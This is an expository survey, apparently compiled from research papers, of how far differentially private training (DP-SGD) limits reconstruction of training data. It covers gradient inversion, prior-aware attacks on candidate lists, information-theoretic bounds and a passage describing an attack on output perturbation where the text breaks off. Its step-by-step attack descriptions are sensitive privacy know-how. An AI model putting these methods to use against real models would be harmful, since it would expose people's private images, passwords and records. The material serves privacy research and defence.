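# Why noise in differentially private training does not reliably stop reconstruction of training data

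## Differentially private training and reconstruction attacks

Differentially private training limits how much a machine-learning model trained on sensitive data can depend on any single record. A reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover a training example, such as a face, a scan or a private message, from the model or from the calculations that produced it. The standard defence adds random noise during training, which gives a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. But the guarantee only limits probabilities, its strength depends on a few settings, and the same amount of noise can hide one record and leave another exposed.

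### The guarantee

Suppose a randomised training algorithm M runs on a dataset D, and also on D′, which is D with one record added or removed. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy (DP) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Together, ε and δ form the privacy budget, and larger values allow more leakage. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records, because an algorithm that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with a δ of about that size.

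Because ε sits in an exponent, even modest-looking values give loose guarantees. The factor e^ε is 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Leaving δ aside, an observer who starts at even odds on whether a record was in the data can become at most 73% sure at ε = 1, but up to 99.97% sure at ε = 8. Practitioners do train at such budgets. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use a common set of labels: strong for ε up to 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak above that. They also point out that no value of ε directly measures how accurately someone could reconstruct a training example.

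### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which each parameter should move to change the model's error fastest), and nudges the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD, in the form Abadi and colleagues gave it, adds clipping and noise:

1. Sample a batch. Each record enters independently with probability q, the sampling rate.
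2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient g to length C, the clipping norm, by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Short gradients pass unchanged.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.

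Without clipping, one unusual example could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to cover it. Clipping limits each gradient's length to C, so adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and σ measures the noise relative to the largest contribution any record can make. The value of C does not affect the privacy calculation, because doubling C doubles both the largest possible contribution and the noise.

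Each step leaks a little, and the leaks accumulate over T steps. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the usual approximation, with a natural logarithm:

ε ≈ q√(T log(1/δ)) / σ.

Doubling the noise halves ε. Halving the sampling rate does too, because a record has no effect on steps that exclude it, and the attacker does not know which steps included it. Quadrupling the number of steps only doubles ε. The approximation comes from a theorem of Abadi and colleagues that leaves its constants unspecified and applies only when ε is small enough relative to q²T, so it shows how ε scales but is a poor guide to its exact value. In their worked case, with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives about 0.85. For the same run, their more careful accounting gives 1.26 and an older composition theorem gives 9.34. A reported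 ε is therefore the best upper bound anyone has proved, and the actual leakage can be much lower.

Much of the work on reconstruction uses another unit, the budget ρ of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced. It rests on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q lie:

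D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α].

An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρα for every neighbouring pair and every α > 1. Gaussian noise meets this condition with equality. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the intuition that an algorithm satisfies zCDP if, by this measure, it is at least as private as adding Gaussian noise.

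The attraction of ρ is its arithmetic. One use of Gaussian noise with multiplier σ costs 1/(2σ²), as *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) states, and the costs of successive steps add. So T steps on the full dataset (q = 1) cost

ρ = T/(2σ²).

Bun and Steinke also proved that ρ-zCDP implies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)) for any δ. A hundred full-batch steps at σ = 10 give ρ = 0.5, or ε ≈ 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) note in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* that ρ ≈ 1.05 implies (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP, a privacy budget that a well-known 2022 study of private image classifiers reported. Sampling with q below 1 lowers the privacy loss further, but no formula this simple gives the reduction.

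Values of ρ from different papers are not directly comparable if the papers define neighbouring datasets differently. Some papers, including Bun and Steinke's, count two datasets as neighbours when one record is replaced, rather than added or removed. Replacing a record can change the clipped sum by up to 2C instead of C, which quadruples ρ for the same σ.

### Membership and content

DP compares training with a record to training without it, so it most directly limits membership inference, in which an attacker decides whether a known example was in the training set. The answer is a single bit, yes or no. In reconstruction, the attacker doesn't have the example and must produce it. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. The search is much harder, since even picking one of a million equally likely candidates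 takes about 20 bits.

Whether membership or reconstruction is the main concern depends on the data. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) gives an example of each. Presence in a medical dataset may itself reveal that someone received a test or treatment, so membership needs to be kept secret. On a social network, everyone can see who has an account, so the main harm would be the recovery of a photograph that a user shared privately. A developer training on social network data might therefore accept a privacy budget that protects the photographs but leaks membership, because it allows a more accurate model.

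A defence that stops membership inference also stops accurate reconstruction, as Balle and colleagues show. Suppose an attacker is given two candidate records, one of which was in the training data. If the attacker can reconstruct the true record with an error of less than half the distance between the candidates, the candidate nearer to the reconstruction is always the right one. Accurate reconstruction therefore implies successful membership inference, but the converse doesn't hold. Someone who can tell which of two photographs was in the training data has learned only one bit, and may be far from able to reconstruct either photograph without being shown it. Balle and colleagues found, in experiments and in a bound on the probability of reconstruction, that privacy budgets far too large to hide membership can still prevent accurate reconstruction.

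### Reading an input off its gradient

Reconstruction is possible because a gradient is a function of the example that produced it, and sometimes a very simple function. A single linear unit, for example, multiplies an input x by weights w and adds a bias b to output z = w·x + b. If c is the rate at which the loss changes with z, then by the chain rule the gradient for the weights is c·x and the gradient for the bias is c. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and c = −0.5, the attacker sees a weight gradient of (−0.10, −0.45, −0.20) and a bias gradient of −0.5, and divides to recover (0.2, 0.9, 0.4).

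Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that the input to any fully connected layer (one in which every unit receives every input) can be computed from the gradients in this way, wherever the layer sits in the network, provided the gradient there is not zero. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) credits the observation to them and to Phong and colleagues (2017).

When a batch contains several examples, their gradients add up, and the division returns only a weighted average of the inputs. But many networks use units that output zero for some inputs, and if a unit is active for only one example in the batch, the division still returns that example. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover such an example, subtract its contribution from the total, and look for others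 that the subtraction has isolated. Without noise, and on networks with a fully connected first layer, they recovered 94 to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 photographs from a single gradient.

Most image classifiers do not begin with a fully connected layer, so attackers search for the training example. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) start with a random "dummy" input and label, compute the gradient this pair would produce in the known model, and measure its squared distance from the observed gradient. They then repeatedly adjust the dummy pair to reduce that distance, keeping the model fixed. As the gradients come to match, the dummy input approaches the training example. The method recovered small images almost pixel for pixel. It also worked on text, starting from meaningless strings of word fragments and nearly recovering three sentences from a conference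 web page after 30 iterations.

Those early tests used untrained networks with smooth activations, which make the attack easier. Geiping and colleagues extended it to realistic trained networks by matching only the direction of the gradient, measured by cosine similarity to the observed one, and by penalising images with too much pixel-to-pixel variation. They recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained 152-layer network. Later attacks extended gradient inversion to large batches, to leakage over several rounds of training and to language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

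Zhu and colleagues also tested noise as a defence. Gaussian noise with variance 10⁻⁴ did not prevent the leak, and with variance 10⁻³ the images were still recoverable but had artefacts. At 10⁻² the attack failed, but the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, fell from 76.3% to 45.3%. These results do not show a failure of differential privacy, because the test did not clip the gradients. Without clipping, the noise had no fixed relation to the largest possible gradient, so it does not yield a privacy budget.

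*Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of calibrated noise with an attacker who controls the model and chooses one whose gradient is the input image x. Under DP-SGD this attacker receives βx + ξ, where β shrinks the image to length C if it is longer, and ξ is noise of standard deviation σC in each of the N coordinates. The shrunken image has length at most C, while the noise has length about σC√N. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, N is 150,528, so at σ = 1 the noise is nearly 400 times as long as the picture. To recover anything, an attacker needs many noisy copies of the same image or good prior knowledge of what it contains.

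### What the attacker sees

Attackers differ first in what reaches them. Many see only the final model. Balle and colleagues attacked from this position on behalf of an *informed adversary*, who knows every training record except the target. They trained many substitute models, each with a different stand-in for the missing record, and then trained a further network to map a model's parameters back to the record behind it. (An attacker who can only send queries to the model, and never sees its parameters, has less to go on.)

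A stronger attacker sees the gradient trajectory, which is every noisy gradient from the run or, equivalently, every intermediate model. Hayes and colleagues gave an informed adversary this access. The adversary subtracts the known records' clipped gradients from each noisy gradient, which leaves the target's contribution plus noise, and then searches for one input that fits the remainders from every step. At large ε, this attack beat the one on the final model by orders of magnitude. The privacy proof for DP-SGD already assumes an attacker with this access. It also covers attackers who see only the final model, because nothing computed from the noisy gradients can leak more than they do, but for these weaker attackers the stated privacy budget may overstate the leakage.

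The remaining attacker sees one client's update. In federated learning, phones or hospitals keep their data and send a central server only gradients or updated parameters. A curious server, or an eavesdropper, can inspect a single client's contribution before the server averages it with the rest. Sending parameters instead of gradients does not help much, because the attacker can estimate the gradient from the change in the parameters and the learning rate (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2025, *Differential Privacy*). The protection DP gives here depends on whether the noise is added before or after the attacker sees the update.

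### Measuring a reconstruction

Whether an attack has succeeded depends on how one scores it. The plainest score is the mean squared error between the N values of the original x and those of the reconstruction y:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Peak signal-to-noise ratio expresses the same error in decibels, relative to the range R of the pixel values, so that higher means closer:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(R²/MSE).

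For pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a PSNR of 20 decibels, and an MSE of 0.0001 to 40. A reconstruction that is too dark but otherwise accurate scores worse on both metrics, which is a problem because clipping rescales the image in this way. Ziller and colleagues therefore add the normalised cross-correlation, which is the covariance of x and y divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the two images differ only in brightness and contrast.

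None of these tracks human judgement very closely. Geiping and colleagues got better-looking pictures from a trained network than from an untrained one, although their PSNR was lower (13.95 against 19.83 decibels). LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), is meant to match human judgement better. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes the calculation as feeding both images through a network trained to classify photographs, taking the activations at several layers, weighting them with learned factors, and adding up the differences. A lower score means the images are more alike.

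An attack can score well without learning anything from the training run. If every record is a centred portrait, an average face will resemble the target before the attacker has seen any output. Bourne and Allison correct for this with a reconstruction ratio, which divides the attack's error by the error of the best guess from prior knowledge alone. A ratio of 1 means training revealed nothing useful. How accurate a reconstruction must be to cause harm also depends on context. In an example from Balle and colleagues, an attack on a photo of a car breaches the owner's privacy if it recovers the licence plate, even if it renders the background badly.

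DP limits how well all of these attacks can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses and however success is measured. So when noisy training fails to protect a record, either the bound was too weak to rule out that reconstruction or the training did not satisfy the bound's assumptions.

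## What a privacy budget promises against reconstruction

The protection a privacy budget gives against reconstruction depends on how easily an attacker could guess the record without the model. A budget that protects a photograph may do little to protect a one-digit code, because the attacker starts with only ten possibilities. Balle and colleagues defined reconstruction robustness to account for this, and proved that differential privacy implies it.

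### Reconstruction robustness

The definition concerns an informed adversary, whose knowledge of the one missing record, the target Z, takes the form of a prior π, a probability distribution from which the target comes. Training runs on the known records D₋ together with Z and produces an output w, which may be the final model or the whole gradient trajectory. From w the adversary computes a guess R(w). An error function ℓ measures how far the guess lies from Z, and the attack succeeds if the error is at most η. Training is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every set of known records and every attack R,

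Pr[ℓ(Z, R(w)) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

The choice of ℓ and η determines what counts as a breach, which Balle and colleagues regard as a policy question. For the licence plate in the earlier example, ℓ could be 0 if the guess has all four digits right and 1 otherwise.

An adversary who never sees w can do no better than name the single most promising record. That guess succeeds with probability

κ = max over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η],

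the baseline success. With n equally likely candidates, and only an exact match counting as success, κ is 1/n. For the four-digit plate it is 1 in 10,000.

The definition assumes that the adversary has the right prior. This is the cautious assumption for a defender, since a mistaken prior can only weaken the best attack. The definition is lenient in another respect, because the probability γ is an average over targets and over the random noise, so an unlucky run can still reveal its target. Bhowmick and colleagues had earlier asked for a guarantee that holds for every output. Hayes and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise cannot provide one, because there is always a small chance of drawing noise that makes the output very revealing.

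### A bound from ε alone

Take pure differential privacy first, where δ = 0. Suppose training had left the target out and run on D₋ alone. The output would then carry no information about Z, and whatever guess the adversary made from it would succeed with probability at most κ. Now put the target back. For each possible target z, let S_z be the set of outputs that lead the adversary to a successful guess. By the definition of DP, including z multiplies the probability of S_z by at most e^ε. Averaging over targets gives

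Pr[success] = E_Z Pr[M(D₋ ∪ {Z}) ∈ S_Z] ≤ e^ε · E_Z Pr[M(D₋) ∈ S_Z] ≤ κe^ε.

If δ is above zero, the same argument gives κe^ε + δ.

Seeing the output can therefore multiply the adversary's chances by at most e^ε. At ε = 8, this raises the chance of guessing a four-digit number from 0.01% to no more than 30%. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out once ε passes log(1/κ), which is 2.3 for ten candidates and 9.2 for a four-digit number. At a budget of 8, this bound thus gives some assurance about the licence plate but none about a one-digit code.

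Balle and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose an adversary knows that the target is one of two records, and that one is e^ε times as likely as the other. If, for every such pair, no output of training helps the adversary do better than guessing the likelier record, then training satisfies ε-DP (for neighbouring datasets that differ by replacing one record). In this sense, differential privacy is reconstruction robustness against an adversary who has already narrowed the target down to two records.

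DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which never satisfies pure DP, so Balle and colleagues derived a second bound from the zCDP budget ρ. As long as ρ is below log(1/κ), the success probability is at most

exp(−(√log(1/κ) − √ρ)²).

One full-batch step at σ = 1 has ρ = 0.5. With ten candidates, the zCDP bound limits the chance of successful reconstruction to 51.9%. The (ε, δ) bound gives no useful limit, because ρ = 0.5 converts to an ε of about 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. After five steps, ρ is 2.5, which is more than log 10, so the zCDP bound gives no useful limit either.

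### The exact trade-off for Gaussian noise

Both bounds lose something by first compressing the training run into a privacy parameter. Hayes and colleagues worked directly with the probability distributions of the output. Let ν be the distribution of the output without the target and μ the distribution with it. Their bound uses the *blow-up function*,

B_κ(μ, ν) = sup{Pr_μ[E] : Pr_ν[E] ≤ κ}.

In words, take every event E that has probability at most κ when the target is absent, and find the one whose probability rises most when the target is present. The event that matters here is a successful guess. On average over targets its probability under ν is at most κ, for the reason given above, so on average its probability under μ is at most B_κ(μ, ν). (The last step needs the blow-up function to be concave in κ, which Hayes and colleagues prove.)

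Mahloujifar and colleagues had earlier found a simple form for the worst case of DP-SGD, in which a run of T steps amounts to T numbers. Each number is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whose mean is 1 if the step includes the target and 0 otherwise. If every step uses the full dataset, a target in that dataset is included in all T steps.

The best event E is then easy to find. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, identifies it as the set of outputs for which the ratio of the two probability densities exceeds some threshold. Here the ratio depends only on the sum of the T numbers. Divide that sum by σ√T. The result is a standard normal variable without the target, and the same variable shifted up by √T/σ with it. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the threshold that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability κ is −Φ⁻¹(κ).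 The shifted variable exceeds it with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ),

and no attack on full-batch training can succeed more often than this.

For κ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(κ) is −1.28. At σ = 1, one step adds 1 to this value, giving Φ(−0.28) = 38.9%. Ten steps add 3.16, giving Φ(1.88) = 97.0%. The number of steps T and the noise σ affect the result only through √T/σ, which equals √(2ρ), so a hundred steps at σ = 10 also give 38.9%. The table compares lists of different lengths at σ = 1.

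| Equally likely candidates | ε at which κe^ε reaches 1 | Highest possible success after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 38.9% | 97.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.33% | 28.9% |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 0.00003% | 0.23% |

When each step uses only a random sample of the data, μ becomes a mixture with no such closed formula, so Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound by simulation. They draw a million outputs from ν, compute the density ratio at each, and average the largest fraction κ of the ratios. The bound can differ between training runs with the same ε if their sampling rates differ, as a later section discusses.

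### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

An upper limit on success could be far above anything an attacker can do. To find out, Hayes and colleagues built a *prior-aware attack*, in which an informed adversary sees the gradient trajectory and holds a list of candidates that includes the target. On full-batch training it works as follows:

1. At each training step, subtract the known records' clipped gradients from the noisy sum, as in the earlier search attack. The remainder is the target's clipped gradient plus noise.
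2. For each candidate on the list, compute the clipped gradient it would have produced at the same model.
3. Score the candidate by the inner product of its gradient with the remainder: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results.
4. Sum each candidate's scores over all the steps, and name the candidate with the highest total.

Suppose every clipped gradient has length C, and a candidate's score is the inner product of its gradient with the remainder. The true candidate's gradient matches the one hidden in the remainder, which contributes C² to its score. Independent noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate adds an error with standard deviation σC², so the ratio of signal to noise is 1/σ at each step. A wrong candidate whose gradient is at right angles to the target's scores zero on average, with the same noise. Over T steps the signal grows by a factor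 of T but the noise only by √T, so the ratio becomes √T/σ, the same quantity that appears in the bound.

The calculation does not depend on the size of the model. In the earlier example of a 224-by-224 colour picture, the noise at σ = 1 was nearly 400 times as long as the picture. But that length is spread over 150,528 directions, and an attacker who already has a candidate needs to check only one of them. Hayes and colleagues accordingly found almost no difference in the attack's success between networks of 7,960 and 796,000 parameters. It also made little difference whether the candidates were handwritten digits or images of random noise, because the attack uses only their gradients.

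Even under these ideal conditions, the attack falls a little short of the bound. With ten candidates whose gradients are all at right angles to each other, it succeeds about 34% of the time after one step at σ = 1, against a bound of 38.9%, and about 92% of the time after ten steps, against a bound of 97.0%. The bound comes from testing each candidate separately against a threshold, while a real attacker must choose one even when several pass.

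To test a realistic model, Hayes and colleagues took an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned its last layer with DP-SGD on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran 100 full-batch steps and gave the attacker ten candidates, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. At ε = 1, 10 and 100, test accuracy was 61.88%, 89.09% and 91.27%, against 93.91% without privacy. Converting each ε to √T/σ, with δ = 10⁻⁵, gives upper bounds on the attack's success rate of roughly 16%, 76% and nearly 100%. Hayes and colleagues report that the attack came very close to the bound at all three budgets, whereas the older bound from ρ was vacuous at the two larger ones.

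A developer might want to release the middle model, because the noise lowered its accuracy by less than five points. But an attacker with a list of ten candidates can pick out the missing training image about three times in four. The same data are much harder to attack without a list. The search attack in the previous section, which uses no candidates, began to work well on CIFAR-10 only at an ε between 1,000 and 10,000.

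Because a real attack comes so close to the bound, a tighter proof could not improve the guarantee for a short list by much. At budgets like these, much of the protection depends on the attacker knowing little about the target, so it is lost when the attacker has a shortlist of candidates. In further tests on handwritten digits, both the bound and the attack's success rate fell as the list grew. The two stayed fairly close for ε below 10 and lists of up to about a thousand. The gap widened with longer lists and larger ε, and it is unclear how much a better attack could narrow it.

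The attack also depends on knowing the other training records, which real attackers may not. Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack without subtracting those records' gradients. With four other records in the training set, it did somewhat worse. With 128, it did no better than chance, because the other records' gradients obscured the target's.

The other condition is that clipping shortens the target's gradient. If the gradient's length L is less than the clipping threshold C, it is not clipped, and the signal-to-noise ratio is L/(σC) instead of 1/σ. At C = 0.1, where clipping affected every gradient, the attack matched the bound. At C = 1, the average gradient length was between 0.5 and 0.9, and the attack fell further below the bound. Hayes and colleagues conjecture that this is a real gain in privacy, which the bound does not reflect because it treats every gradient as having length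 C. If so, the same noise hides some records better than others within a single training run.

### Common records and rare ones

The baseline κ is the success rate of the best single guess, so the most likely record determines its value. Swanberg and colleagues object that this baseline can hide a serious leak. Suppose one user in ten has the password 123456789, and every other password has a probability of one in a million. Then κ is 0.1. An attack that never names the common password but correctly names a rare password in 10% of cases has a success rate of exactly κ, so it would not violate the bound even at ε = 0. Yet nobody could name such rare passwords that often without having learned them from the model.

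*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) credits this objection to Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, who proposed a different standard, *Narcissus resiliency*, in *Data Reconstruction* (2024). This standard compares the attacker's success on the real training data with the success of the same guesses on a fresh dataset from the same source. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) illustrates the idea with a collection of images so common that any large sample contains the Mona Lisa. Reconstructing the Mona Lisa doesn't count as a success, because the guess would be just as correct for a dataset the model never saw. A rare password would almost never appear in the fresh dataset, so recovering it counts fully. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential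 Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), discussed again in the section on choosing noise, also bounds this kind of success.

Swanberg and colleagues' own remedy is to replace κ with p, the prior probability that the particular guess the attacker made would be right. By Bayes' theorem, observing an output multiplies the odds in favour of a guess by the ratio of that output's probability if the guess is right to its probability if the guess is wrong. Pure DP limits this ratio to e^ε, counting datasets as neighbours when one record is replaced. Odds of p/(1 − p) can therefore rise to at most e^ε · p/(1 − p), and turning these odds back into a probability gives

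e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

In the password example at ε = 1, an attacker who guesses the common password has at most a 23% chance of being right, and one who guesses a rare password has at most a 2.7 in a million chance. At ε = 8, these limits rise to 99.7% and 0.3%. The bound is always below 1, and it holds for each output of training, not just on average over the noise. It also extends to attacks on many people at once, provided that what the attacker knows about each person is independent of what they know about the others.

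The remedy is less complete for DP-SGD. Gaussian noise has no finite ε at δ = 0, and the version of the theorem that covers it adds an error term and averages p over the guesses an attacker would make across many training runs. Computing that average requires simulating those runs. Swanberg and colleagues give an alternative that needs no simulation, but it again uses the most likely record, which brings back part of the original problem.

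Their calculations show how much the prior matters in practice. They compared three kinds of secret that a language model might memorize: random nine-digit numbers, nine-digit passwords that people choose, and names in the emails of the energy company Enron. They assumed that the passwords follow Zipf's law, under which a few choices are extremely popular. Their prior for the names came from a language model's predictions based on the surrounding text. They measured harm by the attacker's advantage, which is the rise in the probability of success as a share of the largest possible rise.

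Keeping the advantage at or below 0.05 for even the most guessable secret of each kind required an ε of at most 17.8 for random numbers, 2.37 for names, and 0.25 for passwords. The passwords and random numbers have the same format and length, so the whole difference between them comes from how predictably people choose passwords. Researchers often plant random numbers in training data to test for leaks, and a model can pass that test at a budget that leaves common passwords almost unprotected. A high bound doesn't prove that a common password leaks at that level, though, because the bound may be loose. An attacker would also have tried such a password first even without the model.

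Swanberg and colleagues also checked how close attacks come to their bound. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, with DP-SGD on 100 planted secrets, each with ten possible values. They compared the results with an idealised attack, the best possible against simple Gaussian noise. When the secrets were equally likely, the idealised attack matched the bound almost exactly, as Hayes and colleagues also found on images. A gap remained for passwords and names, which have skewed priors, so the bound can probably be tightened for such cases.

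The actual attack on GPT-2, which used only the final model, came close to the idealised one at ε = 1 and ε = 100 but fell well short at ε = 10. A likely reason for the gap is that the idealised attack uses the leakage from every training step, while the final model may no longer retain secrets it learned early in training.

When a record has only a few plausible values, the bound on reconstruction is hard to interpret even under a strict budget. In another test, Swanberg and colleagues tried to recover individual columns of census records from noisy summary tables at ε = 1. They guessed people's sex correctly 65% of the time, compared with 56% from prior knowledge alone and an upper limit of 84%. Prior knowledge accounts for most of the 65%, so that figure alone would overstate how much the tables revealed.

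### From membership to reconstruction

An attacker who has a list of candidate records can run a membership test on each one and keep those that pass, which weakens the earlier distinction between membership inference and reconstruction. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) works out how accurate the test must be for this to succeed.

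Levi and Dagan consider an attacker who holds a list of n²/τ candidates, where n is the number of training records and τ is a small probability of failure. The training records are random draws from this list. The attacker's membership test must recognise, on average, at least a fraction r of the training records, and wrongly accept any other candidate with a probability of order τ²/n². Levi and Dagan proved that, if τ is also small compared with r, an attacker who applies the test to the whole list will return only genuine training records with probability 1 − O(τ), and will return on average a number of them proportional to rn.

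The false-positive rate is the demanding part. With 1,000 training records and τ = 0.01, the list has 100 million entries. A test that wrongly accepted 1% of outsiders would hide the genuine matches among about a million false ones. The theorem requires a rate of around one in ten billion, which gives an expected 0.01 false matches on the entire list.

Differential privacy rules out such tests at ordinary budgets. By definition, the probability that a test accepts a record that was in the training data is at most e^ε times the probability that it would accept the same record if another had taken its place in training, plus δ. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a test with a false-positive rate of one in ten billion can recognise at most about one in 100,000 training records. The reduction therefore does not avoid the bounds above. It applies to models trained without differential privacy, or with budgets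 loose enough to allow near-perfect membership tests.

The assumptions also heavily favour the attacker, who designs the data distribution, may tailor it to the learning algorithm, and knows the parameter that generated it. Levi and Dagan describe their results as worst-case statements, which do not show that any particular trained model is vulnerable.

The second theorem covers cases where there are too many possible records to search. It concerns stochastic convex optimisation, in which a learner minimises an average convex loss over data from an unknown distribution. The attacker divides an exponentially large set of possible records into a manageable number of categories, uses the learned parameters to work out one candidate per category, and tests only those candidates. For any learner that comes within a small margin a of the best achievable loss on every distribution, using on the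 order of 1/a² records, there is a distribution on which this attack recovers a constant fraction of the training records exactly, in polynomial time.

The construction requires the data's dimension to grow at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of records. For 1,000 records, that is roughly 10²⁴ coordinates, before constants and logarithmic factors. A differentially private learner needs more records as the dimension grows, as Levi and Dagan note, so with only about 1/a² records it could not reach the same accuracy on every distribution. The learners that the theorem shows to be vulnerable can reach that accuracy with so few records because they are not differentially private.

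## How the dimension and predictability of the data set the threshold

Picking one record from a list of ten takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. If the values were independent and every level equally likely, specifying the picture would take 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits. Real pictures take far fewer because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, but even a rough likeness takes many more bits than a choice from a short list. Differential privacy limits how many of those bits training can reveal.

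### Information and error

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues use that limit to derive a minimum error for any attack. Their informed adversary tries to recover one record x, which consists of d numerical values and is independent of the other training records.

1. *Training reveals at most ρ nats about x.* As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence in the definition of zCDP becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two probabilities. So for any two possible values of the target, the resulting output distributions differ by at most ρ on this measure. The mutual information between target and output, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from seeing the other, compares the output distribution for one target with the mixture over all targets. Mixing cannot raise the average divergence, so the mutual information is also at most ρ.
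2. *The attacker's guess contains no more information about x than the output does,* since the attacker computes it from the output and from records that are independent of x.
3. *Little information means a large error.* The differential entropy h(x) = −∫p(x) log p(x) dx measures the uncertainty about x beforehand. At least h(x) − ρ of it remains afterwards, as uncertainty about the error in the guess. Among all errors of a given average squared length, Gaussian noise has the highest entropy, so an error with that much entropy cannot be smaller than Gaussian noise with the same entropy.

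Writing x̂ for the guess, the result is

E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖² ≥ (1/(2πe)) · exp((2/d)(h(x′) − ρ)),

where x′ is x rescaled to have an average squared length of d. The left side is the relative squared error. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an attacker who always guesses zero, which is the best prior guess if the data are centred on zero.

The formula becomes very simple when the d values are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance. Then h(x′) = (d/2) log(2πe), the constants cancel, and the relative squared error is at least

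exp(−2ρ/d).

A privacy budget of ρ = 1.05 implies roughly (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP. For a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072, the attacker's error is then at least 0.999 times what it was before training. With ten dimensions it is at least 0.81, and with one dimension only 0.12. The noise and the budget are the same in all three cases, and the attacker receives at most 1.05 nats. That much information can greatly reduce the error on a single number, but it barely reduces the error when spread over thousands.

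The formula also gives the minimum information needed for a reconstruction of a given accuracy. Halving the squared error takes at least 0.35d nats, or about 1,065 for 3,072 independent values. At σ = 1, a full-batch run would need about 2,130 steps to leak that much. Cutting the error to 1% of its original value takes at least 2.3d nats, or about 7,070.

For other distributions the entropy term matters. If each value is independent and uniform over an interval, the bound is 0.70 · exp(−2ρ/d), which is slightly loose, because the true figure at ρ = 0 is 1. If the values largely determine one another, the data are easier to guess, so h(x′) falls and the bound weakens. Balle and colleagues had already shown, for Gaussian data and for data spread evenly over a ball, that reconstruction is impossible when ρ is far below d. At d = 20, the entropy bound is stronger than theirs for Gaussian data,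 and also for the ball unless ρ/d is close to zero.

### An attack that succeeds above the threshold

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that a bound of this kind is not far too cautious for linear regression, because an attack can work at budgets well above d. Linear regression predicts a label as a weighted sum of the d input values. The learner finds the weights that minimise the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. The loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, which limits the influence of any single record. The learner then adds Gaussian noise once, to the finished weights, a method called *output perturbation*, whereas DP-SGD adds noise at every step.

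At the minimum, the gradients of all the records and of the penalty cancel exactly. The attack uses this fact:

1. At the released weights, add up the gradients of all the known records and of the penalty.
2. Reverse the sign. Without noise, the result would be the target's own gradient, which in a linear model is the target multiplied by a single number.
3. Rescale the result to the length of a typical record.

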